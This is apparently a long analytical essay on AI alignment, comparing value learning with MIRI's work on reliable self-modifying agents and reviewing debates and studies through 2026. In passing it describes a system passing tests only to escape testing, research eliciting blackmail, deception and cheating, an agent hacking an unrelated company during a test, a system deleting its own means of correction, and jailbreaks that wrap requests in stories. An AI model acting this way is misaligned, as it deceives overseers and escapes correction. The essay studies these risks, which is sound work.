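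The same defender argued that knowledge should come more easily than motivation. A system with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the underlying fault will probably cause errors in its other work too, so almost any broad training corrects it. But a system can be an excellent chemist while caring about the wrong thing. A critic objected that developers decide what training penalises, so they can penalise bad conduct just as they penalise false statements. The defender replied with the example of a system whose designers want it to make diamonds. Suppose it actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to do that. It behaves exactly like the intended system, so training does not correct its motivation.

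The example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out a different goal, but not how often training would produce one. The critic suspected that detailed feedback on many kinds of behaviour would make such a goal unlikely.

Soares also objected that people's answers to moral dilemmas contain little of what makes a future worth having, and that a value function has to remain sound when a powerful system optimises it. The experiments in which language models exploited their reward models support the second point. Barnett's standard of human-level judgement doesn't address this point, because it measures accuracy on cases that arise naturally rather than on cases an optimiser has searched for.

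### What Soares wrote in 2015

The written record only partly supports the claim that the difficulty was always about motivation. In his 2015 report, Soares wrote that a superintelligent system would need to both learn in detail what people value "and be motivated by this knowledge". He also described safely extracting preferences from a model of a human as "no easy task", a sentence Barnett quoted against him from the 2016 revision.

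In 2023 Soares defended himself by citing a line from his paper's abstract, that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. That line is missing from the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper's original version. But the original introduction makes the same point with the example of contraceptives, so he drew the distinction before language models succeeded.

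Soares imagined that designers would mark off one part of the system's world model as "the operator" and write explicit rules for extracting preferences from it. Those rules would have to keep working as the system came to describe the operator in terms of cells, atoms and quantum fields. He considered the ability to extract preferences critical in the long run but hard to make immediate progress on. With a language model, people can now get a usable answer about someone's preferences by asking in English, without writing such rules.

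Barnett is right that this is progress on a problem MIRI listed as hard, but it falls well short of the function MIRI wanted. An Arbital passage that Barnett himself quotes describes a function from a complete physical description of the universe to its true value. GPT-4 judges short descriptions that somebody has already written in terms people care about. Given a false report that an operator's friend is safely in hiding, a language model that sees nothing else will approve of the outcome, just as the operator would.

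Neither side offered a test that would settle the question. One commenter asked what evidence could show that a model predicts human preferences without having them. Researchers have made more progress on narrower questions about what models can recognise, how consistently they choose, and how easily a prompt can change their choices.

### Recognising human values in text

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) compared language models' judgements with human labels. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which include benevolence, security and power, and sampled 10,000 texts for each value. One text describes a boy who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game, which counts as support for achievement. Several models rated texts from −10 (strong opposition to the value) to 10 (strong support).

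The ratings matched the human labels on direction 82.5 per cent of the time. When the models ranked texts against one another instead of rating each one, the match rose to 86.8 per cent. The models agreed less with each other, with the sign differing between models in 48 per cent of cases for ratings and 29 per cent for rankings. Rephrasing the prompt alone changed a rating by 3.6 points on average.

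This much disagreement can occur even when no model is especially bad. If three models are each right 82.5 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, they will not all agree about the direction of 43 per cent of texts. With four models, the figure is 54 per cent.

These results fit Barnett's claim that models do well on everyday cases. But recognising that a sentence expresses achievement is much easier than deciding how much achievement should count when it conflicts with someone's safety. Even with rankings, the direction was wrong for more than one text in eight. That error rate may be good enough for an adviser whose user can disagree, but a system that maximised such scores would tend to find the texts they got wrong.

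### Whether a model's choices are consistent

A model can recognise other people's values without having any of its own. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in the choices that models make across many scenarios, and asked whether a single utility function could account for them. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as a bell curve instead of a fixed number. The probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ is then

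$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average utility of an option, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve.

For example, take three options with average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that a model will choose the best over the middle one 84 per cent of the time, and the middle one over the worst equally often. It should choose the best over the worst about 98 per cent of the time. If a model instead chose the worst over the best half the time, no such set of utilities would fit well, and its choices would look more like separate reactions to each question.

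Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became larger. They concluded that more capable models form increasingly coherent values, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them. This is evidence against the idea that models merely repeat scattered opinions from their training data, but values can be coherent without being good, as in a person who always puts his own comfort above other people's lives. Choices between written options may also reflect a consistent character that the model has learned to portray, which might not govern what the model does on a long task with real tools.

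Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined the values that models express in real conversations rather than in constructed choices. This avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire, but the expressed values may not be the model's own, because users choose the topics and a model that helps someone write a sympathetic letter will sound sympathetic.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison so far between language models and people. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, conducted internationally between 2017 and 2022. They converted every set of answers into a position on Schwartz's ten values and measured how far each model was from the average respondent.

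| Respondent | Distance from the average person | Spread of its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.527 | – |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 |

On average, commercial models with unpublished weights were 0.984 from the average person, and open models were 0.752 away. Most models were farther from even their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues concluded that advanced models have a narrow and idealised set of values, and attributed this largely to how developers train them. As evidence, they compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the answers more concentrated and shifted their average. The shift was almost directly towards the human average in the Qwen models, but in a considerably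 different direction in early Llama models.

The claim that the most capable models have the most concentrated values has weaker support. The commercial models' answers were more spread out on average than the open models' (0.159 versus 0.110), and the two Claude models had the widest spread.

Distance from the average person is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned human values. A model could predict exactly how people around the world differ and still give the same answers every time when asked about its own values. Developers want this to some extent, since few users would want an assistant whose answers favored power as much as the typical survey respondent's. The study does show that a model's own answers don't simply reproduce the proportions of human opinion in its training data.

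### Whether the values survive pressure

Zhang and colleagues also varied the situation described in the prompt. They combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each, for 625 combinations. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most easily, while benevolence and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, hardly changed. When models reasoned step by step before answering, their overall sensitivity fell by about 12 per cent, but they became 13 per cent more sensitive to risk.

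Benevolence held steady, but a more direct attempt did change it. In two small models, Zhang and colleagues looked for the least resource-intensive intervention that would shift each value past a set threshold. A prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases, including benevolence in both models. Both models needed further training to shift the value they placed on power.

Some of the paper's evidence for unstable values is less relevant. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were highly consistent at mathematics but gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the tested questions when predicting which emoji belonged with a tweet. That task is subjective, but it has little to do with what a model values.

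Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, are a harder test of whether models have learned human values. A jailbreak might, for example, wrap the request in a story. Replying to Barnett, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences but argued that what matters is whether powerful systems do so robustly. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could prevent jailbreaks without adding filters to a model's inputs or outputs. Filters can make a product safer without changing the model's own dispositions.

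A stronger argument is that jailbreaks prove that no current model has internalised human values at all. Its premises are that text alone can make any current model act against its usual values, and that a system that had internalised those values would not change so easily.

The conclusion follows only if "internalise" is read strictly. Con artists persuade honest people to do harmful things, and nobody infers that the victims had no values. Models also face attacks that people do not, since an attacker can try thousands of prompts on a model that forgets each attempt. But the comparison with people only partly defends the models. A con artist usually has to deceive the victim about the facts, whereas some jailbreaks work even when the harmful request is stated openly. These jailbreaks count most against Barnett's hopes because they suggest that the model's good conduct depends on recognising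 a familiar kind of situation.

Jailbreaks are a weaker objection to a more modest plan, in which a language model only describes human values and other parts of a larger system act on the description. A model that an attacker can get to write something nasty can still judge moral cases correctly in normal use. The plan still needs protection against misleading inputs, which a capable planner trying to maximise a score might produce even without a human attacker.

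Passing a test under pressure would not be conclusive either. Soares warned in 2015 that a system might realise that its operators were observing it and disapproved of its preferences. It would then have a reason to pass every test, since passing would be its only way out of the testing environment.

### The optimists' case in 2026

Some safety researchers have nevertheless become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

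They are optimistic partly because of how language models acquire values. In 2019, when leading researchers debated whether AI could understand human values, many of the best-known systems learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games of Go against itself, and it was unclear how anyone would teach such a system what people care about. Language models, by contrast, first learn from vast amounts of human writing. Garriga-Alonso thinks this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the models also inherit many humanlike motivations.

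The other reason for optimism is that progress has been gradual. Garriga-Alonso expects that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because no single new model will be so far ahead that it can take control. This argument would hold even if models had learned values badly, provided that people noticed the failures, as they eventually did with OpenAI's sycophantic update, and could still correct them. Being able to correct them requires something like corrigibility.

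Even researchers encouraged by these developments think the main test is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects many methods to break down once models are superhuman. The optimists and MIRI partly agree on the facts, but they disagree about how well the good behaviour of today's models predicts the behaviour of systems that people can no longer check.

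### When an agent exceeds its limits

Transformer reports that research designed to elicit misbehaviour has turned up blackmail, deception and cheating. Many early examples came from "model organisms", toy environments in which researchers try to get a real model to misbehave and then see which remedies work. These results show that a model that behaves well in conversation can still misbehave elsewhere. They are poor evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because researchers set up the situations to bring out misconduct. Amodei thinks such problems are particularly likely to appear once AI systems become more powerful than people, since the systems will then have many more possible actions, including ways of hiding what they do.

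Even a clear breach can be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent being tested on its hacking skills breaks into the computers of a company unconnected to the test. If the agent would have said, when asked, that this was wrong, the break-in is an example of the gap between knowing and acting that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. But because the test is about hacking, the agent might treat intrusion as part of the job and be mistaken only about where the test ends.

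Respecting such limits is one of the first things a narrow value learner should get right, and it requires no theory of what people would want in the long run. Testers could not tell from the break-in alone whether the agent misjudged its limits or recognised them and went ahead. Asking the agent, in the same situation, what it has permission to do could help them find out. If it answers correctly but still exceeds that permission, better knowledge of human wishes would not have prevented the failure.

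## Reliable self-modifying agents and how their relevance to safety differs

A system that has learned human values well may lose them when it improves its own code or builds a more capable replacement. People would depend on how well the first system had judged the change. MIRI studied this problem as part of highly reliable agent design. Soares and Fallenstein expected it to arise because people seemed more likely to build a generally intelligent system that then creates a superintelligent one than to specify the superintelligent one themselves.

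### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

A parent cannot check a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because if the parent could predict all of the successor's choices, the successor would be no smarter. Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict what smarter agents will do. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor within this limit.

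Abstract knowledge of how an agent chooses its actions can be enough to trust it. Someone who buys a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but she can predict that it will beat her because she knows it looks for moves that lead to checkmate. A parent agent needs similar grounds for believing that whatever its successor does will serve the parent's goal. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a "smart" military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing methods of program verification could show that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. The general would have to devise strategies that nobody had thought of, so nobody could check its behaviour in the same way.

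Soares and Fallenstein thought an agent might require extremely high confidence before making a dangerous change to itself. Engineers who need such confidence, for example in autopilot software, often use formal logic. MIRI therefore began with agents that act only on proofs, though it expected practical agents to reason mostly under uncertainty.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve building other agents with very similar designs and goals to their own. They called these agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like a pattern of tiles. The simplest version of the model runs into a problem in mathematical logic.

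Let $T$ be the theory in which the parent proves things, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule. It can't foresee which actions the successor will choose, so it can't check the proofs one by one. It has to reason that the successor will have a proof in $T$ that its action is safe, and that the action will therefore be safe. The last step requires

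$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ that the successor might prove. Mathematicians who use $T$ ordinarily believe this, but $T$ itself can't establish it. Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

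1. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$.
2. Add to $T$ the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
3. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, the added assumption creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. The assumption that $\varphi$ is false leads to a contradiction, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

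Let $\varphi$ be the statement that a certain reactor design is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove "if my successor proves this design safe, it is safe" only if it can already prove the design safe itself. To trust the successor about everything, the parent would also have to trust a proof that $0 = 1$. $T$ would then prove that $0 = 1$ and so be inconsistent.

A parent can avoid the contradiction by building a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. Define $T_2$ from $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_3$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_2$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_1$, but an agent that reasons in $T_0$ can't approve a successor of this kind. Each generation might have faster hardware and better ideas, but it would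 accept fewer proofs than its parent. An agent that expected a thousand rewrites would have to start with $T_{1000}$.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in their models but regarded the underlying puzzles as only partly solved. An agent can also trust its later versions too much. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It may leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. If every version can prove this about the next, none of them ever presses the button. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on such agents in a 2015 report, *Vingean Reflection*. Their research agenda described the results as partial solutions in toy models. It acknowledged that the obstacle might seem to be an artefact of formal logic,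 but said that many of the same difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take a different view in *Understanding Trust*. They cite a 2013 observation by Armstrong that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and offer the first basic results for tiling agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if each version of the agent trusts the later ones.

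Some standard ways of making decisions fail this test even when the agent's goal never changes. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth

$$0.5 \times (-10) + 0.5 \times 100 = 45$$

dollars, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed on heads, the two most popular decision theories advise refusal, because paying is now a pure loss. An agent that follows either theory and expects to play the game would therefore like to rewrite itself beforehand so that it will pay. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin fell.

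Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. They assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is then an equally valuable policy that produces the same behaviour without rewriting, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self that it can't predict.

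A more realistic updateless agent chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first press. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability $q$, the expected payoff in dollars is $5q$ for red and $10(1-q)$ for green. It therefore prefers red whenever $q$ is above two thirds, even though choosing green both times would pay more.

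The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, this kind of agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The assumptions rule out coordination failures like this one and allow each rewrite to fix only one other choice. They also require the agent to know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding the move and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

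The theorem leaves open what an indifferent agent would do. It also omits the most likely reason a real system would modify itself, which is to think faster or more accurately. The agent in the model already finds the best action, so it has nothing to gain from a better algorithm. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and write that such theorems are still far from providing significant practical guidance.

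### Logical induction

An agent that thinks about its own future calculations is uncertain about facts it could work out with enough time. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built but not which chute the ball will come out of, because tracing its path takes too long. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs.

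Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, provides a standard for such beliefs. A traditional test of rational belief is whether a bookmaker could offer someone a set of bets that she would accept and that together guarantee her a loss. A reasoner with limited time can't expect to pass this test against a bookmaker who knows all of mathematics. Logical induction requires only that a bookmaker can't find such bets with little computation.

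Logical induction gives an agent a better way to form beliefs about its own reasoning, but it does not by itself yield a theorem about self-modification. Demski and colleagues explain that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute. They are therefore a poor basis for an updateless agent, which relies on what it would have wanted at the start. Demski and Martín Soto combined logical induction with updatelessness in 2023, but the resulting decision theory was not very good and produced no tiling theorem. The 2025 paper proposes further conditions that its authors conjecture would be enough for one.

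### Four cases

Nothing in these theorems depends on what the agent's goal is. A proof that a successor will go on making paperclips has the same form as a proof that it will go on caring for people. Combining good or bad values with reliable or unreliable rewriting gives four cases:

| | Reliable self-modification | Unreliable self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| **Values learned well** | Successors go on pursuing what people value | The system starts well, but a rewrite may change its goal |
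| **Values learned badly** | Successors preserve the mistake and pursue it more capably | The goal may change again, with little chance of becoming a good one |

When a system has learned its values well, reliability can decide whether the outcome is good. Suppose that each rewrite preserves the values with probability 0.99 and that nothing repairs a loss. The chance that they survive 100 rewrites is

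$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the probability is 0.9999 per rewrite, the chance rises to about 0.99. A standard of care that is impressive for a single change may therefore be far too low for a long series of changes.

Making a self-modifying agent more reliable does not help if its values are bad, and may do harm. An unreliable agent might break down before it became dangerous, or behave so erratically that people noticed, whereas a reliable one would keep its faulty goal as its abilities grew. An accidental change is unlikely to repair that goal because too many details have to be right at once, which is also why people can't write a good goal by hand.

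The two kinds of research also differ in whether a capable system would have a reason to do the work itself. Soares and Fallenstein observe that agents have an incentive, by default, to preserve their own preferences. A system with almost any goal would therefore have a reason to make its successors reliable, and might study how to do so or postpone a risky self-modification until it had solved the problem. A system with the wrong values has no similar incentive to correct them. This is a strong reason to think people can leave less of value learning than of reliability research to AI systems.

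Reliability matters even if a system wants to preserve its goals, because it may not know how. If it reasons badly about its successors, it may approve a harmful change with complete confidence. Soares and Fallenstein concede that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about successors, but they thought this step important enough to check separately. Even a careful system might gamble on a modification if it expected a rival to overtake it.

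### How each problem depends on the other

A value learner has to preserve its way of learning as well as what it has learned so far. Suppose a system assigns probability 0.9 to people wanting outcome A and 0.1 to their wanting outcome B. Bringing about the outcome they want is worth 10, and the other is worth 0. Running its value-learning process would reveal which one they want but reduce the value by 0.5. If the system deletes the process, it will pursue A, for an expected value of 9. If it judges outcomes by its later beliefs, as Dewey's formula requires, keeping the process has an expected value of $10 - 0.5 = 9.5$, so it keeps it.

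A system that judged by its present beliefs would do the opposite. It now scores the pursuit of A at 9 and of B at 1, so keeping the process is worth

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 1 - 0.5 = 7.7,$$

and it would rather delete the process and get 9.

Even Dewey's rule protects the process only while the system has enough left to learn. Once its confidence in A exceeds 0.95, deleting the process is worth more than 9.5, so the system deletes it. This is sensible if the confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a faulty rule for interpreting evidence, the system has deleted the means by which people might have corrected it. A designer therefore needs some further reason for the system to remain correctable, which is the subject of corrigibility research.

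Reliability research in turn needs an account of what a successor should preserve. For a value learner, a tiling theorem would preserve the designers' rule for interpreting evidence, along with any mistakes in it. The theorem would also have to ensure that the goal still referred to the same things after a successor changed its model of the world, which is the problem of ontology identification. Soares and Fallenstein list that problem under highly reliable agent design but also rely on it in their account of value learning, so their two categories overlap.

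### Whether nearly right values could be worse than unrelated ones

Some people who worry about extreme suffering argue that bringing a system's values closer to human values isn't always better. A system that pursues only paperclips would have no use for people and would probably leave a world without minds. If the system had instead learned most of what people value, it would aim for a world full of minds, and a mistake about what is good for them could make their lives terrible. On this argument, improving a value learner without perfecting it might increase the chance of the worst outcomes.

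The size of the danger depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a good future is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a terrible one −1,000, and better value learning raises the chance of the good future from 10 to 30 per cent, a gain of 20. If it also raises the chance of the terrible future from 0 to 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 and the improvement is still worth making, but at 3 per cent the loss is 30 and the improvement does more harm than good. The break-even point is 2 per cent. The danger is a real possibility, but the argument alone doesn't show that value learning has passed that point.

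Most of the mistakes discussed so far would not produce terrible lives. Soares's smiling dolls, for example, would be a nearly worthless use of the universe, but not much worse than paperclips if the dolls feel nothing. Christiano replies more optimistically that the correct interpretation of human preferences lies within a "massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". A system with only the vaguest understanding of people can guess that they don't want it to kill them. If its interpretation is anywhere near the right one, it will ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will bring its interpretation closer to the right one.

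This reply works for a system that still takes feedback from people, but it is less convincing for one that acts on a finished set of values and no longer takes feedback. It also depends on what "near" means. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror-image explanation and Carey's programming error both show that reversing the sign of a reward is a tiny change to a program, yet it produces the opposite behaviour. A system with this error would be outside Christiano's crater.

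Reliable self-modification would make a near miss, in which a system's goals are close to human values but not the same, harder to correct because each successor would preserve the mistake. Designers therefore have a reason to keep a system correctable until they have tested its values, even if they could already make those values permanent. Reliable self-modification would not by itself make a near miss more likely, since it does not bring a system's goals closer to human values.

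### What a theory of reliable agents might be good for

The Löbian obstacle is one topic within highly reliable agent design. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the difficulty these topics share. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, but traditional models treat it as if it stood outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent's model of the world must fit inside that world, and the agent has to reason about itself as another physical object.

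Soares and Fallenstein compared the theory they wanted with the theory of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution in which a computer searches a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but engineers can learn from the description what practical chess programs should approximate. MIRI hoped to produce a similar description for general intelligence before anyone built it.

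Supporters have disagreed about how such a theory would make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four answers:

- **Incidental utility.** The research clarifies some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the best use of effort.
- **Deconfusion.** People can't make advanced AI safe while they are confused about what an agent is, much as they couldn't have reached the Moon without calculus.
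- **Precise specification.** The theory will be exact enough for people to build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
- **Prediction.** The theory will be exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however people built it.

The claim about prediction is far more ambitious than the claim about specification. It would cover even a neural network that its developers did not understand, whereas a precise specification could help only if developers adopted the design. The claim that this research is incidentally useful is the easiest to defend, but it gives a funder no reason to prefer the research to value learning.

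### Dewey's appraisal in 2017

Six years after he proposed value learning, Daniel Dewey was leading technical AI safety research funding at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI. His *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) sets out the best case for the research that he could reconstruct after more than 100 hours of work by Open Philanthropy staff. According to that case, people may be unable to intervene once an advanced system becomes capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic.

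Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes would be catastrophic. He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the first advanced systems, and tentatively put the chance at 25 per cent. He had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or avoid a problem in it. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, but it did not seem to have been useful for real systems beyond inspiring two researchers.

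He also gave weight to how few AI researchers supported the work. He accepted that MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia partly explained this. Few philosophers had embraced MIRI's decision theory either, although he considered it a significant advance in philosophy. But outside reviewers had mostly understood the papers they read, and researchers had shown more interest in MIRI's other topics, including value specification and corrigibility.

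Because of these two doubts, Dewey gave the research about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other research, and considered that figure the relevant one for decisions. Both figures are judgements, and he wrote that some parts of his appraisal were very likely miscalibrated or mistaken.

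The alternative Dewey found most promising was to train systems to reason as people do, using human demonstrations and approval. A harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting. This is close to value learning, but it teaches a way of reaching decisions instead of a list of things to want. Dewey thought it suited existing machine learning and might cope better with unforeseen problems, because researchers would not have to solve every important problem of reasoning in advance. He acknowledged that learned rules might be harder to make safe in systems much more powerful than people, and that some of MIRI's theory might be necessary.

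He still favoured funding some of MIRI's work, partly because few others would do it. He respected its staff enough to give their view more than a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

### Replies from Soares and others

Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent but changed its emphasis. He did not expect an advanced system to need entirely bug-free code. He thought a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working, though developers might instead notice the misalignment and be unable to correct it. He worried about early choices that look small but are hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of recording its length, which was still causing security problems decades later.

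He also rejected the idea that each theoretical topic should prevent one particular failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and understanding that reasoning should help with many failures. He thought AIXI had been of limited use because it combined ideas the field already had. He considered better precedents to be the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which help engineers choose the right tools. Sotala compared a theory of agents to temporal logic, which engineers use to state exactly how several processes in a program should share data. Temporal logic does not describe the whole program, and a theory of agents might likewise be useful for one part of an AI system.

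Another commenter thought Dewey's preferred alternative might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano, whose work had inspired much of that alternative, replied that it was concrete enough to criticise and that many of its difficulties would also appear in MIRI's approach. For example, idealised methods of induction have reliability problems like those of machine learning. He concluded that researchers should work on the difficulties common to both approaches before questions such as self-reference and decision theory. His critics also worried that if human overseers forbade a powerful but dangerous technique, a less careful developer might use it and pull ahead.

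Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful. One commenter argued that a sudden jump would favour MIRI's approach, because people might have only one chance to get the fundamentals right, while gradual progress would let them test systems, see warning signs and try several remedies. Another replied that even during slow progress, a system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. A third pointed out that a system with many rivals could not count on becoming that strong, so it might act early and reveal itself.

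Dewey's doubt about applicability has held up well so far. Developers built the leading systems of 2026 using machine learning, including training on human feedback, without a complete theory of rational agency. His hopes for learning from people are harder to assess, because RLHF often rewards answers that people like, whereas he wanted systems to learn reasoning that people would endorse. Neither side's view has yet been tested on a system too capable for people to check, which is the case that matters most to both.

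### AI systems that help build their successors

Developers already use AI systems to help make new ones. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model revises its own answers, and developers train its successor on the revisions.

Unlike the agents in MIRI's models, a language model that writes training code or evaluates another model does not wait for a proof that its successor is safe, so the Löbian obstacle does not directly constrain it. The Vingean principle still applies, because neither the model nor its human supervisors can work out in advance everything a more capable successor will do.

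Developers also give each new model its values through training, instead of relying on the old model to preserve them. This lets them correct earlier mistakes, but they can also introduce new ones. If an existing model writes or rates the training examples, its errors of judgement can reach the next model unintentionally. In that case, value learning and reliable succession are partly the same practical task.

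In his exchange with Dewey's readers, Christiano described a hopeful version of this process, in which an aligned system could spend an hour on a task and train its successor to do the same task in milliseconds. He suggested that a series of such systems might become far more capable while still reasoning in ways that people would endorse on reflection. A commenter doubted that anyone could stop errors from compounding.

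Human supervision can make values much more likely to survive repeated rewrites. In the earlier example, values that survived each rewrite with probability 0.99 had a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites. If people caught and repaired nine in ten losses, the probability for each rewrite would rise to 0.999, and the chance of surviving all 100 to about 90 per cent. The benefit depends on people recognising losses, which becomes harder as the systems do more of the work and the supervisors understand less of it. Developers could begin to measure this problem by training otherwise similar successors with and without an existing model's ratings, then having people compare how the successors behave in situations the ratings did not cover.

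## Why value learning received little attention and how far that has changed

For several years after Dewey's 2011 paper, few people worked on value learning, even at MIRI. In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called a solution to value learning "vital", yet four of their six research topics concerned highly reliable agent design: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The fifth topic was tolerance of human error, and the sixth was value specification. They also observed that researchers put comparatively little effort into aligning superintelligent systems.

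MIRI's researchers gave value learning less space because they thought they could do less about it. They still listed four open problems under value specification: building world models with several levels of description, identifying ambiguities in training examples, modelling the operator, and deciding what to do when unsure what is right. They labelled the first three technical and the last philosophical.

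### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares and Fallenstein looked for tractable problems that few others were working on, that were unsafe to hand over to AI systems, and whose solutions would help with aligned systems in particular.

A tractable problem, in their sense, is concrete and allows immediate progress without a working design for a smarter-than-human system. They thought reliable agent design offered the most such problems. For example, a mathematician can work on the Löbian obstacle with pencil and paper, and others can check the proof. Parts of value learning also qualified. Identifying ambiguities has a fairly precise form in machine learning, which Taylor and colleagues took up in 2016. But Soares described the ability to work out an operator's intentions from a model of the operator as "hard to make immediate research progress upon".

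The problem is even harder when the operators don't know what they want, as when they ask a system to do what they would choose with more knowledge and time to think. One approach has the system search for moral arguments that would settle the operators' views. Soares pointed out that a powerful search might find arguments that are invalid but extremely persuasive. To train the system to avoid them, someone has to label arguments as valid or invalid, but a person who has just read such an argument may well label it valid, so the labels fail in the cases that matter most. He left other questions to philosophy, including whether children, animals and future people count, and how to resolve conflicts between people's preferences.

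Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community already studied it. They thought none of their six topics was very crowded, so crowding can't explain why value learning had a lower priority than the others.

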